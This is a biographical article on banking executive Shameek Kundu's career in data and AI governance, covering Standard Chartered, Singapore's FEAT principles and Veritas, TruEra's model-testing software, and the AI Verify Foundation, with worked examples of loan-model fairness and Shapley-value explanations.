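# Shameek Kundu: from Standard Chartered's chief data officer to the AI Verify Foundation

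## Who is Shameek Kundu, and how did he come to run a bank's data?

Shameek Kundu is a data and artificial intelligence (AI) executive who has spent most of his career in banking. He worked for more than eleven years at Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and rose to group chief data officer. He then joined TruEra, a Californian startup that made software for testing AI models, and later ran the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops open-source AI testing tools and is owned by a Singapore government agency.

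His latest known post is chief AI officer of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB), which he took up on 23 September 2025, according to Shapefin's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025). It is unclear whether he still holds it. In early December 2026, ADCB's *Executive Management*, the bank's list of its most senior officers, included Pedro Sousa Cardoso as group chief digital and AI officer, in charge of AI strategy, but did not include Kundu. However, no report of his leaving has come to light, and the list might not include a chief AI officer who ranked just below the group chiefs. Some older profiles, among them *Shameek Kundu* on the OECD's AI policy site, still give the Singapore job, which he left in September 2025, as his current one.

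Kundu described his early years in a 2021 interview with DataFramed, a data science podcast. The fullest short account of his years at the bank is FST's *Shameek Kundu*, a speaker profile that an Australian conference organiser published near the end of his time there. SalesTechStar's *Former customer joins Truera to help expand its market presence globally* reproduces TruEra's announcement that it had hired him.

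| Dates | Organisation | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until about 2001 | An online retail brokerage in India | Helped build the business; first job | DataFramed interview |
| About 2001 to 2009 | McKinsey | Consultant to European financial firms; associate partner in London | DataFramed interview; SalesTechStar |
| August 2009 to 2013 or 2014 | Standard Chartered | Led technology for finance, risk and compliance, then big-data platforms and innovation | FST |
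| 2013 or 2014 to 2020 | Standard Chartered | Group chief data officer | Shapefin |
| Early 2021 to 2024 | TruEra | Head of financial services and chief strategy officer | SalesTechStar |
| August 2024 to September 2025 | AI Verify Foundation | Executive director | Shapefin |
| From 23 September 2025 | Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank | Chief AI officer | Shapefin |

### Data officers and AI assurance

A chief data officer is the executive responsible for how an organisation governs, protects and uses its data, a separate job from running its computers. A bank may hold one customer's details in its lending, payments and anti-money-laundering systems, with the name spelt differently in each. Someone has to decide which record to treat as correct, who may see it, which country it may be stored in and whether a new lending model may be trained on it. When Standard Chartered (2026) announced its latest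 group chief data officer, Shebani Baweja, it asked her to set the direction for handling data across the bank and to speed up the use of analytics. These aims sometimes conflict, because controls slow down new uses of data, and much of what Kundu said in public while he held the job concerns that conflict.

AI assurance means testing and other checks that give people outside a development team grounds to trust an AI system. When a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, for example, its risk managers, its regulator and the applicants it turns down did not build the model and cannot see how it works. An assurance team might measure how often the model errs for different groups of people, or work out which inputs raised or lowered a given score and by how much, which is called explainability. It might also watch for drift, a change over time in the model's input data or outputs that can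 make it less reliable. Standard Chartered needed such checks when Kundu worked there, and from 2021 to 2025 he worked for organisations that try to supply them.

### Before the bank

Kundu told DataFramed that he trained as an engineer and then took an MBA in finance and systems. The profiles by FST and the Hinrich Foundation, and the reports of his later appointments, do not name his universities. In his first job, in India, he helped to build an online brokerage for private investors. He then spent eight years at McKinsey, the management consultancy, where he advised European financial firms. He was an associate partner in London, the rank below full partner, according to TruEra's announcement and the Hinrich Foundation's profile.

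Kundu left McKinsey for Standard Chartered in August 2009 after eight years, so he must have joined McKinsey in about 2001. TechLaw.Fest's *Mr Shameek Kundu*, a speaker profile from his time at the AI Verify Foundation, credits him with more than 25 years' experience, which means he was working by 2000 at the latest. His time at the brokerage probably fills the gap, and it may have been short.

By this account, Kundu came to data through finance and the systems it runs on. He mentions no work as a statistician or machine-learning researcher. His background fits the job he eventually got, which was more about deciding how a bank may use models than about building them.

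### Eleven years at Standard Chartered

His first responsibility at the bank was technology for finance, risk and compliance. These departments depend on data from nearly every other part of the bank. Finance has to add up the accounts of every subsidiary, risk has to know what a borrower owes across all subsidiaries, and compliance has to notice a suspicious customer at any of them. Whoever runs these departments' systems is likely to learn early where a bank's records are inconsistent.

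Kundu went on to lead the bank's big-data and analytics platforms and its innovation work. As part of the innovation work, FST noted, he brought in technology startups to experiment with. According to Shapefin, he held several managing director posts in data, strategy and architecture during this period. In a large bank, "managing director" is a senior grade that many people hold, and "architecture" is the plan of how the computer systems fit together.

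One project from these years gives an idea of what the platforms were for. The bank had a data lake, a central store of raw data from many separate systems. Such data is hard to use without a programmer's help, so Standard Chartered invested in Paxata, a company whose software let employees in finance, compliance and risk clean, combine and analyse it without technical training. The bank had first used the tool in 2016, on a compliance project. It put its total investment in technology at about US$3 billion over three years. Michael Gorriz, then group chief information officer, spoke for the bank about the deal, so the deal is good evidence about the bank's data work but only indirect evidence about Kundu's part in it.

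It is unclear exactly when Kundu became chief data officer. Shapefin says he held the post for seven years, ending in 2020, which would put the start in 2013. Other accounts say about six years, which would put it in 2014. No dated appointment notice has turned up to settle the matter. The accounts may differ because he took on data while still running technology. DigFin's *Standard Chartered CDO's A.I. agenda*, an interview from his time at the bank, describes him as both chief data officer and chief information officer for enterprise functions, meaning the head of technology for the bank's central departments.

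The date he left is more certain. SCAI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025), a profile for a Singapore government conference on AI, lists him at the bank until 2020. CDO Magazine's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025) gives his time there as over eleven years, which rules out a departure before August 2020. FST still listed him as chief data officer for an event in early November, so he probably left in the last weeks of 2020.

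As chief data officer he sat on the bank's global operations management team and had charge of strategy and governance for both data and AI. FST broke the governance part into four subjects:

- Sovereignty: which country's laws apply to a set of data, and whether the data may leave that country. For a bank that operates across three continents this can decide where it puts its computers.
- Portability: whether customers can have their data moved from one firm to another.
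- Ethics: whether a use of data is fair to the people it describes, even where the law allows it.
- Quality: whether the data is accurate and complete enough for the purpose.

He also spoke for the bank in official discussions of AI, including the group that drafted guidance for Singapore's financial regulator in 2018.

Kundu did much of the work of a head of AI at the bank, but there is no sign that he held that title. FST lists AI strategy among his duties as chief data officer, and DigFin, which gave his titles in full, did not mention one for AI. Standard Chartered (2025) later named David Hardoon to a separate post, global head of AI enablement, reporting to Mohammed Rahim, then the group chief data officer. AI therefore still came under the chief data officer more than four years after Kundu left, which suggests that it had been part of his job too.

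In 2018 Singapore's Institute of Banking and Finance (IBF), the professional body for the country's financial industry, made him a fellow in the technology and operations category. In a statement in IBF's *Shameek Kundu*, he thanked the bank and Singapore for the chance to contribute to "the responsible use of data, AI and Analytics in Financial Services".

### What the bank tried

Kundu's role involved exploring and adopting AI in credit, financial crime compliance and customer analytics, according to TruEra's announcement. The Hinrich Foundation also lists trade finance, which is lending tied to shipments of goods, and surveillance, which in banking usually means watching trades and staff messages for misconduct.

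Most of the pilots he described to DigFin protected the bank from bad loans, fraud, money laundering or cyberattack. In compliance, the bank worked with Silent Eight, a Singapore company that applies AI to fighting financial crime. Kundu called this work "defensive in nature" and wanted to go further. He thought the value of AI in finance was to "expand the safe space in which we can operate", meaning lending to people and in markets where the traditional ways of judging risk work poorly. He thought a chatbot that cut the cost of a call centre was fine but might not be reason enough to adopt the technology. He was more interested in one that let the bank serve a new group of customers.

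Supply chains were one place to try this. A bank may know little about many of the suppliers and distributors that a large corporate client deals with. But if their payments to and from the client pass through the bank, it can see how regularly money arrives and in what amounts, and can use that record in place of a conventional credit history. Standard Chartered was looking at using payments data this way to extend credit limits for suppliers and distributors, though Kundu said it did not intend to automate the loans.

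He described a related idea in June 2019, in Tech Wire Asia's *Can banks use data to delight customers while ensuring privacy?* The bank was exploring whether sensors that tracked the movement of a corporate customer's physical assets could help it offer better financing. He said customer data could also make everyday banking more convenient and personal, help the bank lend to people whose credit history has to be judged by other means, and improve fraud monitoring.

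These projects all need data that banks have not traditionally used, and Kundu was cautious about using it. "We have to be more conservative than fintechs," he told DigFin, referring to financial technology startups. Before the bank used a new kind of data in a risk model, it had to ask whether the customer had agreed to that use and whether the result would be ethical. He preferred to talk about data portability rather than "open banking", the usual name for schemes in which banks share customer data with other firms. "Portability" better conveys that banks can receive data as well as share it, and Kundu was especially interested in what a bank might do with a customer's records from a phone company.

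He also argued that this caution could help banks commercially. In DigFin's *Bank data chief*, he said that banks could outcompete the big technology companies once they learned to use the data scattered across their departments, because they are built to put compliance and governance around it. This is plausible, because a customer might well trust a regulated bank with phone records sooner than a startup. But the controls also slowed Standard Chartered's adoption of AI, and an executive whose job was governance had an interest in presenting it as an advantage. His case would be stronger with an example of a bank that had won business from a technology company this way.

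Kundu also gave no figures in the interviews for loans made, fraud prevented or errors reduced. When he spoke to DigFin, some of the ideas were still conceptual and others were in development, although he said that at least one lending service, with a technology company he declined to name, was close to launch. It is fair to conclude that the bank was trying AI in many places under his watch, but how much of it worked is not on record.

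In another experiment relevant to Kundu's later career, the bank was working with a California technology firm to try to write ethical checks on AI into software, so that it would not have to rely on human judgment for them. "Explainability of A.I. decisions is key," he told DigFin, adding that "Humans alone can't govern A.I." A committee can review a handful of models a year, but it cannot inspect every decision those models make. Kundu did not name the firm. TruEra fits the description and had Standard Chartered as a customer by early 2021, but identifying it as the firm is a guess.

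### How the job changed

In the DataFramed interview, Kundu described two changes in data work during his years at the bank. When he started, the work was defensive, meant to satisfy regulators, control risk and keep information safe. By the end, it was also meant to help the business grow. Interest in data had also spread, from a few specialists up to the chairman.

His remarks at the time suggest that the move towards growth was incomplete. Most of the AI he described to DigFin was still defensive, and the projects aimed at clients were largely plans or pilots. The ambition had clearly changed, though, as the bank's spending on data tools for ordinary employees also suggests.

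The change in audience probably mattered more for what he did next. Specialists can argue about a model in technical terms, but a chairman, regulator or customer has to rely on someone else's assurance that it is sound. By the time Kundu left Standard Chartered, he had spent several years as the person expected to give that assurance, and he had already told an interviewer that people could not do it without better tools.

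## What part has he played in drawing up guidance on AI?

Kundu has served on at least four official bodies concerned with AI: a committee of Singapore's financial regulator, a forum run by two British regulators, an international partnership of governments, and a council that advises the Singapore government. His role on the Singapore regulator's committee is the best documented. That committee helped write the FEAT principles, a short guide to the responsible use of AI in finance. Speaker profiles show that he was a member of the other three bodies but give few details of his work there.

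### The FEAT principles

FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In April 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced a committee to work on the guide. OpenGov Asia listed its ten members. David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, co-chaired it with Hsieh Fu Hua, a former chairman of the Singapore bank UOB. Two other members were advisers, and six came from industry: Kundu for Standard Chartered, and executives from DBS, UOB, OCBC, the insurer Allianz and the Singapore Exchange.

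MAS published the result in November 2018. Its 14 principles cover decisions that a financial firm makes with AI or data analytics. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report on financial inclusion, reprints them in full. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a bank for a loan of S$20,000 and a credit model rejects her application. The table applies one requirement from each heading to her case.

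| Heading | One requirement | The shopkeeper's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The firm can justify using a personal attribute as an input | If the model uses her age, the bank needs a good reason, such as evidence that age helps to predict repayment |
| Ethics | AI-driven decisions meet at least the ethical standards of human ones | If a loan officer may not reject people for living in a poor district, the model may not either |
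| Accountability | Customers can ask for a review, and the firm considers verified information that they add | She can send records of steady takings from an account at another bank, and the bank should weigh them |
| Transparency | On request, the firm explains clearly what data it used and how the data affected the decision | The bank tells her, for example, that two late card payments counted against her |

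Under the principles, the bank should also answer for a model it bought from a supplier, just as it would for its own. The bank may still refuse her the loan, and its decision may even systematically disadvantage a whole group of people, provided that it can justify this.

SCAI's profile calls Kundu an author of the principles, which is fair if it means that he belonged to the group that drew them up. He sat on the committee whose members would "co-create the guide", according to MAS's announcement of the committee, which Mondo Visione reprinted. But MAS issued the document as its own. It also took in comments from financial firms, industry associations, technology providers and academics, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018). Neither announcement says who wrote which parts. Some of the principles resemble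 what Kundu told DigFin about checking that a new use of data was ethical, but most banks' data chiefs would probably have said something similar.

### Veritas

A bank that wanted to follow the principles still had to work out whether its models met them. The Edge Singapore pointed out that MAS had set no minimum standard and no method of verification. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, by Gradient Institute, a research organisation that later worked on the problem, adds that the principles did not specify which, if any, of the many mathematical measures of fairness a firm should use.

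Whether a model counts as fair can depend on how fairness is measured. For example, a bank might have 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, of whom 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 140 people. It is fair by one common measure, because everyone who would repay gets a loan. It is unfair by another measure, equal approval rates, because it approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other. The bank could instead approve 70 from each group, but it would turn down ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. Under FEAT, the bank could use the perfect model if it could justify the gap, though the principles do not specify what counts as a justification.

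MAS set up the Veritas consortium to deal with such questions. The Edge Singapore reported that it began with 17 members, while Gradient Institute puts it at more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms. The work started with fairness. During 2020, a team that included Gradient Institute, HSBC and UOB wrote a method for assessing systems against the fairness principles. Credit scoring was among the first uses it looked at, according to slides from a 2021 webinar at Télécom Paris.

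The second phase covered the other three headings. The results included assessment methods for all four headings and a free, open-source toolkit, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore led industry consortium publishes assessment*. The toolkit calculates fairness measures automatically and can connect to a firm's own systems, The Asian Banker reported. Four teams did the core work, each on real business uses. Swiss Re and Accenture applied the fairness method to insurance underwriting. UOB, AXA and Accenture applied the ethics and accountability method to marketing and to detecting insurance fraud. Standard Chartered was on another team.

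Kundu had by then left the bank for TruEra. He has said that TruEra reviewed, for the consortium, how explanations are presented to users. This was a gap in the principles, which call for "clear explanations" without saying what makes one clear. A data scientist may be content with a list of inputs and their weights, but the shopkeeper needs to hear that she was using most of her credit limit, and perhaps what would change the answer next time. The evidence for the review is Kundu's own account, and it describes a contribution by his company, which had a commercial interest in explanations. There is no evidence that he had a seat on the consortium himself.

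MAS was arranging for the Veritas toolkit to become part of a wider Singapore framework for testing AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. Its partners in this included the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that owns the AI Verify Foundation, where Kundu later worked.

### Britain, the Global Partnership and Singapore's council

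The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave, launched the AI Public-Private Forum in October 2020. They wanted to hear from banks, technology companies and academics about what was holding back AI in finance, what risks it carried and whether firms needed more guidance. The forum's final report, published in February 2022, covered data, governance and model risk (the danger of relying on a faulty model), but made no rules.

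Kisaco Research, a conference organiser, listed Kundu as a member of the forum in a profile from his time at TruEra. The National Press Foundation, an American group that trains journalists and had him brief its fellows in July 2022, described him as a past member, which fits the forum's dates. The forum started around the time he left Standard Chartered, so he may have joined as a banker and finished as a supplier to banks. That would affect how to read his advice, since banks and their suppliers had different things to gain from stricter testing. The profiles do not specify whom he represented or link him to any part of the final report.

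His roles at the Global Partnership on AI sound more substantial. Governments founded the partnership in 2020 to support research and practical projects on responsible AI, and expert groups did much of its work. Kisaco Research describes Kundu as one of Singapore's representatives. SCAI's 2025 profile lists him as co-chair of the working group on data governance.

He also co-led a project there on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without seeing all of it. One of these, federated learning, lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. Those changes can still leak some information about patients, so engineers often add protection such as random noise. According to Kisaco Research, Kundu's project aimed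 to show such methods working in practice, so that "AI for good" projects could get access to data under proper controls. The subject suited Kundu, who had dealt with rules on moving data between countries at Standard Chartered. The profiles do not cover what the project built or whether anyone used it.

The fourth body, Singapore's advisory council on AI and data ethics, advises the government on the ethical and policy questions that AI raises for businesses. Kundu was a member by July 2022, according to the National Press Foundation, and still one in April 2025, according to SCAI. No specific advice from the council can be traced to him. After he joined the government-owned AI Verify Foundation in August 2024, he was only nominally an outside adviser to the government, and the OECD accordingly classed him as a government expert.

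### His views on regulation

In 2021, when he was at TruEra, Kundu said that financial regulators had been reasonable about AI and that more explicit rules could help by reducing uncertainty. A bank that cannot tell whether its regulator will object to a model may decide not to use it, or may spend months on unnecessary checks. With clear rules, it would know which checks are enough. Kundu's view may well be right, but he had an interest in the outcome. Clear rules would also have been good for TruEra, because a bank that has to show it has tested its models is a likely customer for testing software.

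He also thought a bank's existing risk specialists should manage the risks of AI, with knowledge of those risks spread among them rather than held by one central team. The shopkeeper's loan shows why this might work. If the model's predictions of who will repay are wrong, that is a credit risk, which the bank's credit staff already understand. The privacy staff would handle a leak of her data, and the security staff would handle an attack on the model. A central AI team would know more about models than these specialists, but less about lending, privacy or security.

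A central team has some advantages, though. People who understand AI well are scarce, and a bank may not be able to put one in every department. Specialists can also miss a problem that affects several departments, as when lending and fraud teams separately buy products built on the same flawed model. A bank can combine the two approaches by having a small central group keep track of its models and set common standards, while the specialists judge the risks in their own fields.

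### The argument over voluntary guidance

MAS did not intend the FEAT principles to be prescriptive, as OpenGov Asia noted when they were published. The obvious objection is that a firm can endorse them and change nothing. A bank could choose a measure of fairness that its model passes and call the model fair without breaking any rule. Customers would find this hard to challenge because they get an explanation of a decision only if they ask for one. The committee's make-up adds to the worry, since most members worked for firms the guidance would apply to and the published list includes nobody from a consumer group.

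Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that detailed rules would have been premature in 2018. A test that suits lending may be useless for fraud detection, and a regulator that wrote one test into law might have been stuck with it. MAS also supervises these firms, so it can ask a bank hard questions about guidance that is not legally binding. It followed its principles with Veritas, which supplied methods and software for checking models against them.

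This is a good defence of starting with principles, but a weaker one of relying on them alone. Veritas showed that willing firms could assess their own models, but a firm with something to hide had little reason to try. Kundu's wish for more explicit rules puts him somewhere between the two sides, and MAS has since moved in the same direction.

### MAS's guidance in 2026

On 7 October 2026 MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on the firm's capabilities apply from 7 October 2028.

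The guidelines are more detailed than FEAT but still leave firms much choice. The main expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that firms make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement, deal with the risks of third-party AI, and match their efforts to the size of the risk. Boards and senior managers have to provide the oversight, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) led with a point that was already in the 2018 FEAT principles.

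MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but breaking them can count against a firm when MAS assesses how risky the firm is. That may be enough to change behaviour. When MAS consulted on a draft, from November 2025 to January 2026, Conventus Law called the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but expected it to mean major compliance work. MAS said that respondents gave "strong support" to an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. Financial firms would probably prefer that to fixed rules, so their support is little evidence of whether it protects customers.

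The draft also covered who in a bank should manage AI risk. According to CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions*, the draft called for a central, up-to-date inventory of all the ways a firm uses AI and, where the overall risk was material, a committee drawn from several departments. This is close to the combined approach, because the inventory puts the information in one place and the committee can include the specialists Kundu wanted to rely on.

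As with FEAT, MAS has asked the industry for practical detail. In March 2026, before the guidelines were final, it published a handbook with case studies, which a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organisations had helped write. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

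## Why did he move to TruEra, and what did he do there?

Kundu joined TruEra in early 2021 as chief strategy officer, head of financial services and head of its new Singapore office. Standard Chartered already used the startup's software, so TruEra introduced him as a "former customer".

### From customer to executive

Will Uppington, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen founded TruEra in 2019. Uppington had worked at software companies, and Datta and Sen had spent more than six years at Carnegie Mellon University researching how to explain AI models, according to *Building Trust in AI* (Chen, 2020), a post by an investor who sat on TruEra's board.

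Standard Chartered announced its partnership with TruEra the day after the startup's public launch in August 2020. The bank wanted to use machine learning for core lending decisions in several countries, but its data scientists often struggled to explain in detail how such models reached a decision. The bank's *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI assisted decision making* (2020) describes a pilot on a "challenger" credit model, which a bank tests against the model it already uses. TruEra's software identified the inputs that drove the risk scores and looked for proxies, which are inputs that seem neutral but track something like race or gender. A postcode, for instance, can be a proxy for race if people of different races tend to live in different districts.

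In the pilot, the bank found that it could drop 20 to 30 of the roughly 140 pieces of data the model used on each applicant with no material effect on the predictions. Sam Kumar, who ran analytics for the retail bank, explained in InformationWeek's *Unmasking the Black Box Problem of Machine Learning* why dropping data could also reduce bias. A 22-year-old whose credit cards were in her parents' names may lack data that an older applicant has, and a model that relies on that data may score her inaccurately. The bank did not publish how many decisions would have changed.

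It is unclear how much Kundu had to do with the pilot. The bank's announcement quoted three of its executives but not Kundu, and the teams involved came from retail analytics, risk, digital and technology. He was in charge of AI governance for the whole group, so he presumably knew the work well. Still, it is safer to apply the description "former customer" to the bank than to him.

In TruEra's announcement of his appointment, which SalesTechStar reprinted, Kundu said he moved because the company was working on problems that both financial firms and their regulators recognised, and because he found the chance to help it grow and shape its path "extremely attractive". He later talked about the speed and focus that a startup had given him in a 2021 WatersTechnology podcast interview, *Former Standard Chartered CDO details AI in capital markets and regulators’ approach*.

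His work at TruEra was mainly commercial. SCAI says he led business development and strategy. The Singapore office served clients across Asia-Pacific, and his team also helped the company expand in Europe. TruEra hired Lofred Madzou, a specialist in AI policy, into that team to help organisations prepare for new rules. Harish Sharma, a former head of model risk at Bank of America, became an adviser on financial services. People like these would be useful to someone selling to banks because they know what a regulator or a risk department will ask. There are no public figures for the sales Kundu brought in.

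### What the software did

Kundu told DataFramed that the product had two parts. The first checked a finished model for accuracy and for bias against a group of people before a company put it to use. It also checked for overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training data that will not recur, and for instability, which happens when a model's results shift too much as conditions change.

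The second part monitored the model in use and traced any drift back to its cause. Suppose a lender's average credit score falls from 0.55 to 0.48 in a month. The applicants might be riskier, or the data might be wrong. If the software finds that nearly all the fall comes from the income input, staff can look there first. They might discover that a new application form asks for monthly income where the old one asked for annual income. They should then correct the form, because retraining the model on the bad data would make matters worse.

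The software ran on the client's own systems, so a bank did not have to send customer records to a startup or across a border. Kumar told InformationWeek that Standard Chartered wanted software that would work alongside its existing machine-learning platform.

### How to explain one loan score

The method behind TruEra's explanations comes from game theory, the mathematics of how people compete and cooperate. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a payoff that several players earned together. When the method is applied to a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the average. Snowflake's profile of TruEra co-founder Anupam Datta lists early work on these "Shapley values" among his research.

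A hypothetical model scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 using only income and repayment history. The average score is 0.40, and one applicant gets 0.80. How much did each input contribute to the extra 0.40?

The method starts from the average and reveals her details one at a time. The expected score is 0.50 with her income alone, 0.60 with her repayment history alone, and 0.80 with both. How much an input adds depends on whether it is revealed first or second, so the method averages over both orders.

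| Order | Income adds | Repayment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| History first | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income contributed 0.15 and history 0.25, which add up to the full 0.40. If either input always came first, it would get too little credit here, because the two together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

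Two inputs have two possible orders and three have six. For the 140 inputs in Standard Chartered's model, the number of possible orders has more than 240 digits, so software has to use shortcuts or estimate from a sample.

The answer also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Datta told InformationWeek that a bank explaining a refusal has to compare the applicant with people it might have approved. If approved applicants score 0.90 on average, the same 0.80 falls 0.10 short, and the contributions will be different. The method explains only the model, so it can show that income raised the score, but not that people with higher incomes are more likely to repay.

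### "Broad but shallow"

Kundu told DataFramed in 2021 that the use of machine learning in finance was "broad but shallow". He estimated that 50 to 65% of firms used it beyond pilots, but only 10 to 20% in a way that mattered to profits. He drew on a Bank of England survey, a study by the Singapore state investor Temasek, and 35 interviews of his own.

The survey is the best of the three. *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), which the Bank of England produced with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that two thirds of the 106 firms that responded had machine learning in live use. Only 14% had more than ten live applications. The regulators had sent the questionnaire to 287 firms, however, and warned that the answers leaned towards larger firms and those already using the technology, so the true share of users was probably lower. The number of applications is also a poor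 guide to profit, since one good fraud model may be worth more than ten minor ones.

Temasek's study, *AI Ethics and Governance is Heralding a New Era for Financial Services*, was much smaller. It surveyed 39 decision-makers at banks and insurers in March 2021 and classed the firms of about five of them (13%) as leaders. It defines leaders as companies that use responsible AI effectively in most of their processes, which again is different from making money with it. Kundu's interviews could have filled that gap, but he did not publish them, and it is unclear how he chose the people. His general picture was believable, but the 10 to 20% is best read as an informed guess.

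He gave examples in *Is AI really set to transform the banking industry?*, an August 2021 article for the London newspaper City A.M. Many banks used AI to process loan applications faster or monitor existing loans, but still mostly decided whom to lend to with traditional scorecards, which award points for things like income and past repayment. In the fight against financial crime, AI helped investigate false alerts from older monitoring systems but had not replaced those systems. He warned that without more trustworthy AI, much of the industry faced an "AI winter", a period when disappointment reduces interest and funding.

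His figures are now out of date. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported that by October 2026, 86% of British financial firms in the regulators' latest survey had adopted AI. Comparisons within this series need some care, because the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives 58% for 2022, lower than the two thirds of 2019. Firms are unlikely to have abandoned machine learning in between, so the difference probably reflects which firms answered.

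Depth is harder to compare. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an international survey led from Cambridge, 40% of financial firms said AI had increased their profits and 43% saw no change. That looks like a clear advance on Kundu's 10 to 20%, but some of the increases may be too small to matter much. Only 14% called AI transformational for their strategy, and 55% found its value difficult to measure. Kundu had not changed his mind by February 2024, when Citi's *Building Trust in AI for Large-Scale Adoption in Financial Services* (2024) summed up his view of AI's effects on finance so far as "widespread, shallow, and inconsequential".

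### His case for testing

Kundu thought the main obstacle was a lack of trust, because banks could not be sure that a model would stay reliable over time. In 2021, he gave several arguments for why the usual ways of getting that assurance were inadequate.

Money laundering was one of his examples. A lending model can learn from past loans because the bank eventually finds out who repaid, but models for catching launderers have few confirmed cases to learn from. A bank that reports a suspicious payment to the authorities seldom hears whether it was criminal, and laundering that nobody noticed is recorded as ordinary business. A model trained on those records may learn to recognise what investigators find suspicious rather than actual laundering. This helps to explain why AI had done better at sorting alerts, where the bank at least knows which ones its staff dismissed. Testing software can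 only partly address the problem, because no test can measure how many launderers a model misses if nobody knows who they are.

He also doubted that banks should rely on human review, because someone who has approved 99 correct outputs may well approve the hundredth when it is wrong. The Bank of England had found that keeping a person in the loop was among the most common safeguards. His argument is strong against having someone approve every output of a model that is nearly always right. It is weaker if the bank sends reviewers only the doubtful cases, or inserts known errors to check whether they are paying attention.

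A related dispute was whether banks should use only models simple enough to understand directly, such as small decision trees. Kundu told WatersTechnology that there was room for complex models too, with explanations worked out afterwards, and that banning them could hold back innovation. He said that for many tasks involving images, text or speech, no simple model performed nearly as well. He had seen some firms use a complex model to find a promising pattern, check whether the pattern made sense, and only then add it to a simple model that made the decision. A bank that does this knows what went into the decision, but may give up some accuracy.

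He also discussed with DataFramed the difficulty of governing models that a bank buys rather than builds. Any buyer can require the supplier to show how it trained and tested the model, run the model on its own past cases and compare the results with what happened, and restrict what the model may decide until it has a good record. Of these checks, the supplier's evidence takes the least effort to obtain and is the easiest to accept without enough scrutiny.

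This problem has since grown a great deal. In 2019 firms mostly built their own machine-learning applications. By 2026 outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms considered most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to a Chinese account of a Financial Times report (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

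Like his call for clearer rules, these arguments suited a company that sold testing software. In the City A.M. article, he listed four things the best banks were doing, including bringing in technology to test and monitor models. But he had already called for better tools to govern AI while at Standard Chartered, before he had anything to sell, and the arguments are mostly sound regardless of who makes them. Yet as late as 2026, Garvey and colleagues found that only half of financial firms had adopted methods for explaining AI, and about two thirds were not monitoring it for bias.

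### The sale to Snowflake

While Kundu was at TruEra, the company expanded its work from models that score loans to applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It released TruLens, a free, open-source library for testing these applications. TruEra's "RAG triad" is a set of three checks for applications that look up documents and then write an answer from them. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot about the fee for repaying a loan early, the triad checks whether the documents the chatbot found are about early repayment, whether they support its answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. TruEra also used smaller language models for this kind of checking to lower the cost.

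On 22 May 2024 Snowflake, an American company that stores and processes other firms' data, announced an agreement to buy TruEra's platform. Snowflake's customers were building AI applications on the data they kept there, and Snowflake wanted to help them test and monitor those applications for problems such as bias and made-up answers. The companies did not disclose the price. TruEra had raised about $43 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Snowflake promised to keep TruLens open source.

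Shapefin, a trade publication, later wrote that Kundu was "instrumental" in the sale, but it gave no evidence and is so far the only source for the claim. When Snowflake welcomed many of TruEra's engineers and executives, it named the three co-founders but not Kundu. The co-founders also signed TruEra's own statement, which doesn't mention him, though it lists Standard Chartered first among TruEra's customers. CDO Magazine covered his second appointment after TruEra but made no claim about the sale. A chief strategy officer could easily have helped to find a buyer or negotiate with one, and companies often leave such people out of their announcements.

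## What did he do at the AI Verify Foundation, and where did he go next?

Kundu became executive director of the AI Verify Foundation in August 2024, three months after Snowflake announced its purchase of TruEra's platform. His best-documented work there was a trial in which outside specialists tested generative AI applications, most of them already in use. After about thirteen months, he returned to banking as chief AI officer of ADCB.

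### What the foundation is for

The foundation started in 2023 and belongs to IMDA. Its free testing tools include Moonshot, a toolkit for people who build applications on large language models. By mid-2025 the foundation had about 200 member organisations.

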